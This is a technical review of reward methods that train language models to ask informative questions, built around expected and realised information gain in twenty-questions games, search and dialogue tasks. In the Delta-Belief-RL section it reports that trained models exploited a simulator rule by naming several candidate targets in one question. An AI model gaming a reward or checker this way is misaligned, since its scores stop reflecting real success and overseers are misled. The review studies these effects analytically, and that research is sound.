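Mazzaccara and colleagues first demonstrated that EIG could serve as the training signal. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in every role, and no person or stronger model judged the questions. For each of 10,000 games, a program chose eight candidates, four from each of two categories, from a pool of 66 animals, garments, weapons, fruits and vegetables. The questioner saw this list and wrote a question. The same model then answered the question for each candidate, and the program calculated the EIG from the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. If the split was uneven, the questioner tried again. Once a question split the candidates evenly, the model answered it for the hidden target, and the game continued with the remaining candidates.

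The result was 55,000 pairs of questions, one with an EIG of 1 and the other with an EIG below 0.8. With eight candidates, a question can split them 4–4, 3–5, 2–6, 1–7 or not at all, which yields 1, 0.95, 0.81, 0.54 or 0 bits. Because of the 0.8 threshold, the rejected opening question always separates a single candidate or none. After an even split, only four candidates remain, and separating one of them yields 0.81 bits, just over the threshold, so every rejected question from the second turn on has no expected gain. The pairs therefore include many examples of avoiding useless questions but none of preferring an even split to a nearly even one.

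DPO then adjusts the model to reduce the following quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives to a question, π₀ is the probability the original model gives to it, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The constant β controls how strongly the loss holds the model to its original behaviour. At the start of training π and π₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero. The loss falls when the good question gains probability relative to the bad one. EIG is used only to decide which question is the good one, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

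For comparison, Mazzaccara and colleagues also used plain fine-tuning to train a version to reproduce games made up only of evenly splitting questions. Generating the games took about four days on a single graphics card, and each kind of training took another 12 hours.

In testing, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the questions. The INLG sets contained new items from familiar categories, "Things" contained everyday concepts from new categories, and BigBench mixed concrete items with abstract ones such as jealousy and representative democracy. There were 29 games from BigBench and 90 from each of the other sets. The last two columns of the table cover successful games only.

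| Test set | Training | Success | Questions | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLG, 8 candidates | None | 56.7% | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| | Fine-tuning | 46.6% | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| | DPO | 68.9% | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| Things, 8 candidates | None | 51.1% | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| | Fine-tuning | 42.2% | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 61.1% | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities, 8 candidates | None | 71.1% | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| | Fine-tuning | 46.7% | 5.5 | 0.39 |
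| | DPO | 72.2% | 5.1 | 0.47 |
| INLG, 16 candidates | None | 44.4% | 9.5 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 51.1% | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| BigBench, 29 candidates | None | 17.2% | 8.8 | 0.31 |
| | DPO | 31.0% | 8.1 | 0.28 |

DPO shortened successful games on every test set and raised EIG on all but one. These two measures overlap, since a useless question both lengthens a game and lowers its average EIG. The effect on success is less certain. The win rate rose on all five sets, and from 53% to 61% over all 389 games, but on the celebrities set the difference was a single game.

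Much of the improvement came after a "no". On the INLG sets with eight candidates, 74% of the untrained model's questions after a "no" had no expected gain, like the question about mammals in the fox game. DPO reduced this to 62%. After a "yes", the share stayed at about 60%, so most of the trained model's questions still had no expected gain. On the same sets, the trained model asked fewer constraint-seeking questions, which are about shared features (40% of its questions, down from 53%). The ones it still asked divided the candidates better, and their average EIG rose from 0.42 to 0.62 bits. The trained model also started naming candidates sooner.

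Plain fine-tuning also shortened successful games and raised EIG, but it lowered success on all three sets where Mazzaccara and colleagues tested it. Only DPO used examples of questions to avoid. Fine-tuning also used the whole text of each game, so the questioner may have been learning to imitate the answers too. The experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop in success.

On BigBench, DPO raised success while EIG fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits. EIG fell from 0.29 to 0.24 on abstract targets and was almost unchanged on concrete ones, at 0.33 and 0.34. Because the averages cover only successful games, a model that starts to win harder games can lower its average. A questioner can also win by naming candidates one after another, and naming one of 29 equally likely candidates has an EIG of only 0.22 bits. About 62% of the trained model's questions on this set named a single candidate.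 However, wins rose only from five to nine, so the result depends on four games.

### Expected gain as a reward during play

The pairs for DPO come from the model before training. As the model improves, it stops making many of the mistakes in the pairs and may make others that they don't cover. Hartmann and colleagues avoid this with Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG), which they use with GRPO and which scores new questions throughout training. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) takes a similar approach but, instead of EIG, rewards the rise in the probability of the correct target.

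ASIG has a list of 1,000 targets in 20 categories, including rivers, professions and musical instruments. In each round of training, the program picks 100 targets and has the questioner play against the simulator. It then takes a point from one of these games and has the questioner continue from there in eight different ways, each up to three questions long.

The program estimates EIG by the BED-LLM procedure, with up to 15 hypotheses. Both the hypotheses and the answer probabilities come from the model in training, so the questioner's own beliefs determine its reward. The total reward for a continuation that starts at turn t is

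R = (α / Z_E) Σ γ_Eᵏ EIG(t + k) + (β / Z_O) Σ γ_Oᵏ r(t + k)

The first sum runs over E questions and the second over O questions, both starting at k = 0. The outcome reward r is 5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. The weights α and β set the importance of the two parts, the factors γ reduce the value of later questions, and each Z is the sum of the corresponding factors, which keeps a longer sum from counting for more. Hartmann and colleagues set E to 1, O to 3, β to 1 and γ_O to 0.9. The formula then becomes

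R = α EIG(t) + [r(t) + 0.9 r(t + 1) + 0.81 r(t + 2)] / 2.71

Only the first question receives a score for its EIG. The outcome part depends on when the correct guess comes.

| Correct guess | Outcome part of the reward |
|---|---|
| At the first question | 1.85 |
| At the second question | 1.29 |
| At the third question | 0.79 |
| Not within three questions | −1.00 |

EIG can add at most 1. Even a correct guess at the third question is worth 1.79 more than no correct guess, so winning outweighs any difference in EIG. Early in a game, however, probably none of the eight continuations finds the target. If none does, they all have an outcome part of −1, and only EIG can distinguish them.

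Near the end of a game, the outcome part of the reward can favour informative questions by itself. Suppose the elk, the buffalo, the fox and the hamster are equally likely and the answers are reliable. Asking about hooves splits the animals evenly, so it has a higher EIG than naming one of them. A model that asks this first and then names the remaining animals always finds the target by the third question, and its outcome part averages 1.04. A model that names one animal after another fails a quarter of the time, and its outcome part averages 0.73.

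In preliminary runs, the models rarely guessed. Hartmann and colleagues therefore set α to zero for the first 20 of 40 rounds, so that the model learned to name targets from the outcome reward. They then raised α to 1.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on 100 animals and 100 plants, two categories left out of training. The table gives the percentage of games won within 20 questions, with the standard deviation over five rounds of testing.

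| Model | Targets | Untrained | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Animals | 7.6 ± 1.8 | 21.0 ± 4.8 | 19.2 ± 4.0 |
| 7 billion | Plants | 6.8 ± 1.6 | 16.6 ± 2.1 | 22.8 ± 2.2 |
| 14 billion | Animals | 35.0 ± 2.0 | 39.2 ± 3.6 | 26.4 ± 4.8 |
| 14 billion | Plants | 11.8 ± 1.9 | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 21.0 ± 4.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success in both categories. The larger model improved by 4.2 and 1.8 points, each only about twice its standard error. ASIG won more games than BED-LLM on animals and fewer on plants, and it was 25 to 36 times faster. Training changed scores on three general benchmarks by at most 0.2 points and slightly improved the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MediQ, a benchmark of simulated medical interviews.

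One published game, in which the target was a honey bee, shows the kind of mistake that training can remove. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model learned that the animal lived on land and in groups and ate plants, and evidently treated it as a large mammal. It used most of its remaining questions on sheep, horses, camels, llamas and other mammals, and lost. The trained model first asked "Is the animal a mammal?" and found the bee with its eleventh question.

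### Expected gain without an outcome reward

The ASIG results don't show how much of the improvement comes from EIG. Hartmann and colleagues did not train a model on the outcome reward alone for all 40 rounds, or one on EIG alone, and they leave separating the two to future work. Their models trained on the outcome reward alone for 20 rounds before EIG was added, but they report results only for the finished models. They also don't report whether the average EIG of the questions rose. The 7-billion model, which improved more, guessed specific targets more often after training, while the 14-billion model did so about as often as before. The outcome reward could therefore account for much of the larger improvement.

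Kriz and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. They trained Gemma-4-E4B with ASIG's EIG reward and no reward for winning. When neither version reasoned before asking, the trained model did no better than the untrained one. With reasoning switched on for the test, it did much better, even though it hadn't reasoned in training. This suggests that EIG from a small model's own beliefs is a weak signal by itself. It doesn't settle the question for ASIG, because Kriz and colleagues used a different model and didn't train a version with the outcome reward for comparison.

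Their own method, AR-BED, shows that EIG can be enough when the beliefs come from elsewhere. It uses a fixed list of 200 animals, and GPT-5 estimates the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal. The program updates the animals' probabilities by Bayes' rule, so weak evidence such as a "yes" to "Is it cute?" still counts. If wₙ is the current probability of animal n and pₙ gives its answer probabilities, the reward is

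EIG = H(Σ wₙ pₙ) − Σ wₙ H(pₙ)

The model reasons before each question, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning together with the question. GPT-5 is needed only in training.

AR-BED won more games than the untrained model in all four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. It also won more than ASIG with reasoning in every category except celebrities, where the two were about equal. On animals, it won 43.3% of games and averaged 0.48 bits per question. The test animals had not been targets in training, but they were on the list of 200 animals that defined the reward, so plants are a stricter test. On plants, it won 40.7% of games. When the list had only 100 animals, the win rate fell to 28.0% on plants but only to 41.3% on animals. With the longer list, the model apparently learned distinctions that were also useful outside the category.

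Both the outside beliefs and the reasoning seem to matter. A version of AR-BED that never reasoned improved on animals, celebrities and countries, while the corresponding version of ASIG did not. But this version of AR-BED did worse than the untrained model on plants.

### Rewards for later questions

To reward questions that lead to better ones, Kriz and colleagues also added up EIG over two or three questions, giving later ones less weight. They first tested this in an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. Twenty-four tests were in three groups of eight, and only one group was informative in each case. The remaining test revealed which group was informative but provided no information about the disease, so its own EIG was zero.

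A model with 0.6 billion parameters learned to begin with this test when the reward covered two steps, but not when it covered one. After five tests, the answers were enough to identify the disease in 75.0% of cases with the two-step reward and 30.2% with the one-step reward. Each figure comes from a single training run.

In the game of twenty questions, looking ahead made little difference. Over three questions, the model with the two-step reward gained about 0.02 bits more per question than the one-step model. A questioner who can usually find a fairly even split has less reason to give up information now for a better question later.

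*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* describes a way to train without rewards. A Bayesian program keeps explicit beliefs and always asks the question with the highest EIG. The language model learns to imitate both the program's questions and its written record of those beliefs. This gives the model direct examples of how to update a belief, which a reward for questions trains only indirectly. However, when the researchers left a task out of training, they found no transfer to it from the other tasks.

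## Can the gain actually obtained replace the expected gain?

Calculating EIG requires averaging over the hypotheses that might be the target. During training, however, the program already has the correct target, so it can measure how much more probable that target becomes after the questioner gets an answer. Many training methods use this *realised information gain* as the reward and never list any other hypotheses.

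### One game and the average over many

Let p(target) be the probability that the model gives to the correct target before an answer, and p(target | answer) the probability it gives afterwards. The realised gain is

gain = log₂ p(target | answer) − log₂ p(target)

If the hidden animal is the fox, the answer to "Is it a bird?" is "no". The fox's probability rises from 1/8 to 1/4, so the question gains one bit. "Is it a fox?" would gain three bits. If the hidden animal were the elk, "Is it a fox?" would gain only 0.19 bits, because the elk's probability would rise from 1/8 to 1/7. Averaged over all eight possible animals, "Is it a fox?" gains 0.54 bits, which is its EIG.

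The same is true of every question if the model's beliefs are correct. This means that targets and answers occur as often as the model expects and that the model updates by Bayes' rule. The average of −log₂ p(target) over all targets is then the entropy before the answer, by the definition of entropy. After a particular answer, each target occurs with the probability that the updated belief gives it, so the average of −log₂ p(target | answer) is the entropy that remains after that answer. Averaging over the possible answers gives the expected remaining entropy, and therefore

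average gain = H(hypothesis) − average over answers of H(hypothesis, given the answer) = EIG

A single answer can also make the target less probable. Suppose the target is the fox and the answerer gets one answer in ten wrong. A correct "no" to "Is it a bird?" raises the fox's probability from 12.5% to 22.5%, a gain of 0.85 bits. A wrong "yes" lowers it to 2.5%, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average, weighted nine to one, is a gain of 0.53 bits, which again equals the EIG.

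The realised gain depends partly on luck, so it can mislead in any one group of attempts. GRPO compares attempts at the same game, so they all have the same target. If the target is the fox, opening questions about birds, large hoofed animals, the fox and the hamster gain 1.00, 0.42, 3.00 and 0.19 bits respectively. The average is 1.15 bits. The bird question falls below it, so training makes that question less likely and makes naming the fox much more likely.

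This error averages out over many games. If each of the eight animals is the target once, the bird question's reward is on average 0.28 bits above its group's average, the same advantage as when EIG is the reward. Most versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the spread of the rewards in the group, which changes their size but, in this example, not their order.

Over a whole game, the gains add up to the target's final log-probability minus its initial one, because each turn starts from the probability that the previous turn reached. With ideal beliefs, the gains would therefore total three bits in both versions of the fox game in Mazzaccara and colleagues' paper, even though one version includes a needless question about mammals. Only the turn-by-turn scores show that this question contributed nothing. A training program that uses the realised gain has to reward each turn separately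 or subtract a small penalty for every turn.

### When the model's beliefs are wrong

A language model's beliefs are rarely correct in this strict sense. Let q stand for the true probabilities, meaning how often each target and each answer occur in games with the same conversation so far, and let p stand for the model's beliefs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hutson and colleagues used to compare new weights with old ones, here measures how far the beliefs are from the truth:

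D(q, p) = Σ q log₂(q / p)

with the sum running over the hypotheses. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.

Each of the model's log-probabilities equals the true one minus an error term:

log₂ p(target) = log₂ q(target) − log₂ [q(target) / p(target)]

The same holds after the answer. Averaged over the true targets, the error term before the answer is the divergence D(q, p) at that point. Averaged over targets and answers, the error term afterwards is the expected divergence that remains. Subtracting the "before" line from the "after" line gives

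average gain = I + D before the answer − average D after the answer

Here I is the true mutual information between the target and the answer, which is the EIG for a questioner with correct beliefs. When p equals q, both divergences are zero and the expression reduces to the earlier result. The derivation doesn't assume that the model updates by Bayes' rule, so it also covers the inconsistent beliefs that Filbry and colleagues found.

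The average reward thus includes more than the information in the answer. It also rises when the answer corrects an error the model already had, and falls when the model's beliefs remain wrong afterwards. Suppose the model has heard "no" to "Is it a bird?" but still gives each of the eight animals 12.5%. Only the four mammals actually remain, at 25% each, so the divergence is one bit. Suppose also that the model correctly removes every animal the next answer rules out. All values in the table are in bits.

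| Next question | EIG from the model's beliefs | True mutual information | Average divergence afterwards | Average realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a mammal? | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Is it a large hoofed animal? | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Is it a fox? | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

"Is it a mammal?" adds no information to the conversation, yet it receives a full bit because the answer makes the model rule out the birds. If the reward were EIG computed from the model's own beliefs, this would be the best of the three questions. The realised gain ranks the question about hoofed animals first, because it is calculated using the known target and so partly reflects the truth. But it still ranks the redundant question above naming the fox. Correcting the false belief has practical value, since the model can't find the target otherwise, but the model could have corrected it without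 using a turn by applying the earlier answer.

The divergence before the answer is the same for every question at a given point in a conversation. If a program starts all attempts in a group from one such point, as Hartmann and colleagues do for ASIG, subtracting the group's average removes this term. If it compares turns from different conversations, the term stays, and the possible gain is larger in conversations where the model has made a larger mistake.

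Some researchers define the realised gain as the fall in the entropy of the model's belief. This also averages to EIG when beliefs are correct, but it can reward a mistake. If a model assigns equal probability to four animals and then becomes certain that the target is the elk, entropy falls by two bits even if the target is the fox. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recognise this problem in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*. Their method, InfoReasoner, trains models to look up documents and instead rewards the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer.

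### Delta-Belief-RL

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues use the realised gain as a reward in the game of twenty questions and call their method Delta-Belief-RL. They trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to identify common English nouns within 20 yes/no questions. The models wrote their questions without reasoning first, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 simulated the user.

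After each answer, the program appends the words "Is the secret" to the conversation and calculates the probability that the model would continue with the target. This probability, bₜ, is the model's belief in the target after turn t. The questioner never sees the target while it writes its questions.

Before training on this signal, Auzina and colleagues checked that it tracks progress. When the Qwen3 models read games played by the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, their belief in the target rose from turn to turn, and it rose faster in games that ended in a win. The researchers also had models write eight questions per turn, simulated an answer to each and kept the question that raised the belief most. This significantly increased success, but the method can't be used in actual play because choosing the question requires knowing the target.

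The reward for turn t is

rₜ = r_end + λ max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) + penalties

Every turn of a winning game receives an r_end of 2. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one. The weight λ is 0.1. The formula ignores falls in belief, which made training more stable. With natural logarithms, an answer that doubles the target's probability adds 0.07, slightly more than the 0.05 penalty for the turn.

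For each target, the model plays 16 games, and GRPO compares them turn by turn:

advantageₜ = (rₜ − average of rₜ over the 16 games) / standard deviation of rₜ over the 16 games

The third question of one game is therefore compared with the third questions of the other 15. In StarPO, the comparison method, GRPO gives each game a single score and credits all its questions equally. StarPO also penalizes long games but has no belief reward.

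Both methods started from models first trained to imitate winning games played by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models were then trained on 1,000 words and tested on 433 others. The table gives the average share of games won over eight attempts at each word.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Imitation only | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, then StarPO | 16.5% | 24.4% |
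| Imitation, then Delta-Belief-RL | 24.8% | 33.7% |

The differences between the last two rows are far larger than the variation of just over one point between attempts. In other comparisons, the paper gives 35.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model under the same conditions. The lead shrinks if a word counts as solved after one win in eight attempts; for the larger model, the scores are then 64.0% and 59.1%. Delta-Belief-RL also reduced repeated questions faster than StarPO did.

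Delta-Belief-RL differs from StarPO in both the belief reward and the turn-by-turn comparison, so the table can't show how much each contributed. In the 4-billion-parameter model, belief in the target rose faster after training with Delta-Belief-RL than after StarPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter model showed no visible difference in this respect, yet its success rate was about 50% higher than with StarPO, so something other than faster belief updates must explain much of its improvement.

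One possible explanation is that the simulator declares a win whenever a question mentions the target, even in passing. The trained models learned to exploit this rule by adding examples to their questions. One model asked whether the plant was a grain or another crop and named wheat, rice, corn and potatoes as examples, which tested a category and four possible targets in one turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 won just 14.4% of its games and Qwen3-235B 8.8%, partly because their instructions didn't mention the rule. The comparison with StarPO is fairer, since models trained with either method practiced on the same game and could learn the same trick.

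A published game also shows that the trained 4-billion-parameter model can still improve. The target was "honeycrisp", a kind of apple. The model asked whether the fruit was an apple, a pear or an orange, and the simulator replied "Yes". The model then asked about bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples, and later about cherries, although the answer had already excluded them all. It did not find the target until its nineteenth question.

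### Longer games, other simulators and other tasks

Delta-Belief-RL trained models on games of at most 20 turns. When Auzina and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter model with up to 50 turns, its success rate kept rising and ended 26 percentage points above StarPO's. The model had evidently learned more than a fixed sequence of 20 questions.

The 4-billion-parameter model also did well with simulators that weren't used in its training. With Qwen3-235B answering, it won 31.2% of its games, compared with 17.5% for the model trained only by imitation. With DeepSeek-V3.2 answering, the figures were 37.6% and 16.5%. These simulators are all language models, so the results are weak evidence of how people would answer.

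The researchers then tested the model on three other tasks without training it further. Their version of Guess My City has 185 cities, and the simulator may reply with a full sentence. In Murder Mystery, a detective questions characters and inspects evidence to find the culprit. In the customer service task, the model has to find the cause of a fault from a customer's vague complaint. All three tasks allow 20 turns. The table gives the lead over StarPO on the first attempt.

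| Task | Test cases | Lead, 1.7 billion | Lead, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 185 | 3.6 points | 12.6 points |
| Murder Mystery | 50 | 24.5 points | 28.5 points |
| Customer service | 200 | 5.1 points | 11.1 points |

The model trained with Delta-Belief-RL needed nine questions to identify the Indian city of Ujjain, asking about its religious and cultural importance. The StarPO model went through Indian states one at a time and needed 16. The performance gap between the two models on this task narrowed when they had several attempts, probably because few cities remain once the country is known.

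The lead in Murder Mystery is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Each case has at most five suspects, and a wrong accusation doesn't end the game. A model could win by accusing one suspect after another, so part of the lead could come from accusing more readily.

The customer service task is closest to ordinary use. In one case, a car vibrated when standing still. The model trained with Delta-Belief-RL asked about the engine, the oil, the ignition and the fuel system, and identified the worn engine mount with its tenth question. The StarPO model used its turns asking about the make of the car and failed. The simulator made this harder by calling the car a Honda in some replies and a Toyota in others, but the make was irrelevant to the fault.

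### Known answers in web search

The realised gain can be used even when no person answers the questions. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (IGPO; Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train models that answer factual questions by searching the web. The model's search queries serve as its questions, and the search results as the answers. A dataset supplies the correct answer to each factual question.

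After every search, the program inserts the correct answer where the model would write its own and calculates its probability. If the answer consists of L tokens, the small pieces in which a language model writes text, the gain is

gainₜ = (1 / L) [log π(correct answer | first t turns) − log π(correct answer | first t − 1 turns)]

where π is the model in training. Dividing by L makes no difference within a group, because all attempts have the same correct answer and GRPO rescales their gains. The final turn receives an outcome reward for the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one.

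IGPO credits each search with its own gain plus all later rewards. Before rescaling, the gains in this sum add up to the final log-probability of the correct answer minus its log-probability before the search. A search that finds nothing can therefore get credit if it leads to a better search. Delta-Belief-RL credits a question only with the immediate change in belief and the outcome of the game.

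Wang and colleagues tested each part of the reward separately on Qwen2.5 models. The scores, out of 100, measure word overlap with the correct answer and are averaged over seven sets of factual questions.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Realised gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

This comparison isolates the effect of the reward, unlike the one with StarPO. Rewarding the realised gain alone worked about as well as rewarding the outcome alone, and rewarding both worked much better than either. The combination helped the smaller model most, probably because weak models more often fail at every attempt in a group. In those groups, the realised gain still distinguishes attempts that came closer to the answer.

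*A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same signal but compares each search only with searches at the same turn, as Delta-Belief-RL does with questions. Other papers that build on the signal use a different model to do the scoring. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) uses a frozen reference model, and *TIPS* uses a teacher model.

### Scoring the next action instead of the answer

A request such as "book me a flight next week" has no correct answer whose probability a program could track. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) instead measures how much the user's reply changes what the model does next. If the model asks about the departure airport and the user says "Oslo", the model will probably search for flights from Oslo, which it would have been unlikely to do without the reply.

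The program takes the next action that the model actually wrote and calculates its probability twice, once with the reply in the conversation and once with the phrase "No information found." in its place. For an action of L tokens,

gain = (1 / L) [log π(next action | conversation, reply) − log π(next action | conversation, placeholder)]

Here too π is the model in training. Both probabilities are for the same text, so the difference comes only from the reply. The extra calculations made training take about 1.6 times as long.

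Kong and colleagues prove that the average gain equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. Their proof replaces the placeholder with an average over all the replies that the user might have given. With the actual placeholder, and leaving aside the division by L, the algebra of the previous derivation gives

average gain = I(reply; next action) + D(π̄, π₀)

where π̄ is the model's next-action distribution averaged over possible replies and π₀ is its distribution after the placeholder. If the words "No information found" themselves make the model behave unusually, the second term inflates the reward. Kong and colleagues report that other placeholders gave similar results, which suggests that the problem is small in practice.

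A more basic difference from IGPO is that the next action may change for reasons unrelated to what the user wants. A misleading reply can change it as much as a helpful one, and a fact that matters only three turns later may not change it at all. Kong and colleagues also prove that a model can't succeed reliably without collecting a minimum amount of this information. For example, always identifying one of eight equally likely intentions takes at least three bits. But a large gain doesn't guarantee success.

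InfoPO therefore combines the gain with an outcome reward. It weights the gain most heavily when all attempts in a group have the same outcome, and less as their outcomes diverge. Kong and colleagues tested the method on three collections of tasks. UserGym includes travel planning and guessing games, ColBench has the model write code with a user, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms. GPT-4o mini played the user. The table averages 13 scores, one of which can exceed 1, so it allows only a rough comparison.

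| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Best other reinforcement learning method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| InfoPO without the outcome reward | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

Without the outcome reward, InfoPO improved the 7-billion model only a little and left the 4-billion model slightly worse than before training. IGPO's gain alone worked about as well as the outcome reward. The tasks are different, but this is probably because IGPO's gain depends on the correct answer and InfoPO's doesn't.

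The full method did best on ColBench, where the 7-billion-parameter model's code passed 53% of the hidden tests, compared with 46% for the best other method. On τ²-Bench, it led by only about one point in each of the three areas. An extra signal should have helped most there, because at the start of training all attempts had the same outcome in 76% of the groups. Apparently, a signal for every turn can't make up for the model almost never completing a task.

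Most of the highest gains came from sensible questions. Among the top tenth of turns by gain, 59% were requests for specific details the task required and 12% were general open questions. In UserGym, the gains also moved towards the first few turns as training went on, so the model was learning to clarify the request before acting on it.

### What the replacement saves and what it requires

Using the gain actually obtained mainly reduces computation. ASIG needs a list of hypotheses for every question it scores, while Delta-Belief-RL calculates the probability of one word. IGPO requires even less computation because it appends one copy of the correct answer per turn to the finished conversation and scores all the turns in a single pass.

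Doing without a list of hypotheses also removes a source of error. If the true target is missing from ASIG's 15 hypotheses, the estimated EIG covers only wrong ones, whereas the realised gain always includes the target. Because the program needs only the answer it received, the questions can be open-ended, unlike those of BED-LLM, and the answer can be a sentence or a page of search results.

| Method | What the program scores | Scoring model | What the score requires |
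|---|---|---|---|
| ASIG | Possible answers under up to 15 hypotheses | Model in training | A list of hypotheses |
| Delta-Belief-RL | The correct target | Model in training | The correct target |
| IGPO | The correct answer, per token | Model in training | The correct answer |
| InfoPO | The model's next action, with and without the reply | Model in training | A reply and a next action |

Another option is to keep a fixed list of answers. *BALAR* (2026) describes training a model to question simulated patients. A frozen model assigns probabilities to a set of clinical answers before and after each reply, and the reward is the fall in entropy, so training doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. This means it can reward questions that make the frozen model more confident in a wrong answer, a problem InfoReasoner avoids.

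Whether the realised gain trains better questioners than EIG remains open. Hartmann et al. and Auzina et al. used different models, words and rules, and neither group trained the same model with both rewards. In principle, EIG gives a steadier signal because it averages over the possible targets, but it depends entirely on the questioner's beliefs about them. The realised gain is noisier but depends at least partly on the truth.

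The realised gain also can't help a finished model choose its next question, because the target is unknown at that point. Even in training, it works best when there is one correct answer with one usual wording. If the reference answer is "Albert Einstein", a model that becomes more confident in "Einstein" may receive too small a reward. InfoReasoner deals with this by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same, which loses some of the saving in computation.

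Grouping can't help when several different answers are equally good. Auzina and colleagues warn that rewarding belief in a single reference answer could then make a model's output less varied. For example, someone who asks for a dinner recipe might be happy with a curry or a risotto. If the reference answer is the curry, a question that leads to a risotto would earn no reward, or even a negative one.

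## How can the reward fail to produce useful questions?

A reward for information can favour the wrong questions even when the program calculates it correctly. Choosing each question for the largest gain from the next answer can make the whole conversation longer, and an overly helpful simulated user can make a vague question score highly. If the model ignores the answers it gets, even good questions earn no reward.

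### The best next question and the best sequence

*Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search* (Nelson, Meder and Jones, 2018) describes a game with eight equally likely monsters, in which the player can ask about a few fixed features or name a monster. Asking about shape splits the monsters four to four and yields one bit, but it is better to begin by asking about colour, which splits them three to five and yields only 0.95 bits.

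The averages in the table depend on how evenly the player's next question can split the remaining monsters. Once she knows the shape, four monsters remain, and no available question splits them more evenly than three to one. If she begins with colour and five monsters remain, she can still split them two to three.

| First question | Expected gain from the first question | Expected gain from the first two | Average number of questions to identify the monster |
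|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 bits | 1.81 bits | 3.25 |
| Colour | 0.95 bits | 1.91 bits | 3.13 |

Shape is strongly correlated with the other features, so learning the shape makes later questions less informative. The problem disappears if the player can ask about any group of monsters, because she can then always find a nearly even split. Ordinary language allows almost this much freedom, since a questioner can ask "Is it an elk or a fox?", but a doctor choosing among a few laboratory tests has less.

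Nelson and colleagues prove that choosing the question with the largest immediate gain always gives the best first question when there are fewer than eight hypotheses, or when the player can ask about only two features. They also simulated about a million random games with up to 18 hypotheses. Choosing by immediate gain did worst in games with 18 hypotheses and correlated features, some common and some rare, where it chose the wrong first question 10% of the time. The failure rate rose with the number of hypotheses, so it is probably higher in games with a hundred hypotheses.

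People are short-sighted too. In *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults*, Meder, Nelson and colleagues tested 151 children and 101 adults in a game where finding the best first question requires planning. The children searched as efficiently as the adults, but both groups mostly considered only the next step.

Choosing the largest immediate benefit, known as greedy choice, is often good enough. Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that it falls short of the best possible strategy by at most a limited factor in any problem with diminishing returns, where the expected benefit of an action never increases as more answers come in.

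EIG does not satisfy this condition. In the animal game, the question about large hoofed animals is worth 0.81 bits at first and a full bit after a "no" to "Is it a bird?" A related measure does satisfy it: the share of the original probability that a question is expected to eliminate. For the same question, this share falls from 3/8 to 1/4. When answers are reliable and every question is yes/no, both measures are highest for the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly, so the guarantee also covers greedily choosing questions by EIG.

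Rewarding the expected information gain of a single question does not cover a question whose only value is to make other questions informative, such as the test in Kriz and colleagues' artificial diagnosis task that showed which other tests would help. Kriz and colleagues rewarded the gain over two steps instead. Nelson and colleagues recommend the same approach for choosing questions, treating two questions in a row as one question with more possible answers. In the monster game, looking two steps ahead is enough to favour asking about colour. However, a program that considers 15 questions at each point would have to evaluate 450 follow-up questions, 15 for each of the two possible answers to each first question.

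### Adding up gains over a conversation

A less compute-intensive way to credit a question for what it leads to is to add the later gains to its own, as IGPO does for web searches. The intermediate log-probabilities cancel, so the sum is the target's final log-probability minus its initial one. A rise in probability from one in eight to certainty therefore earns three bits whether it takes three turns or twenty.

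This cancellation connects the realised gain to an older result in reinforcement learning. Designers often add extra rewards to help a program learn faster, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

extra reward = γ Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

Here the potential Φ can be any function of the situation, and γ is the factor by which the program discounts later rewards. The realised gain has this form when Φ is the log-probability of the target and γ is 1. In games that end, the potential must also have the same value at every ending.

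Games that end in certainty about the target meet that last requirement. Among these games, the summed gain cannot change which way of playing is best, although it may help the model find that way sooner. Lost games end with different beliefs, so the sum rewards getting closer to the target in those games. The sum does not reward speed in either case.

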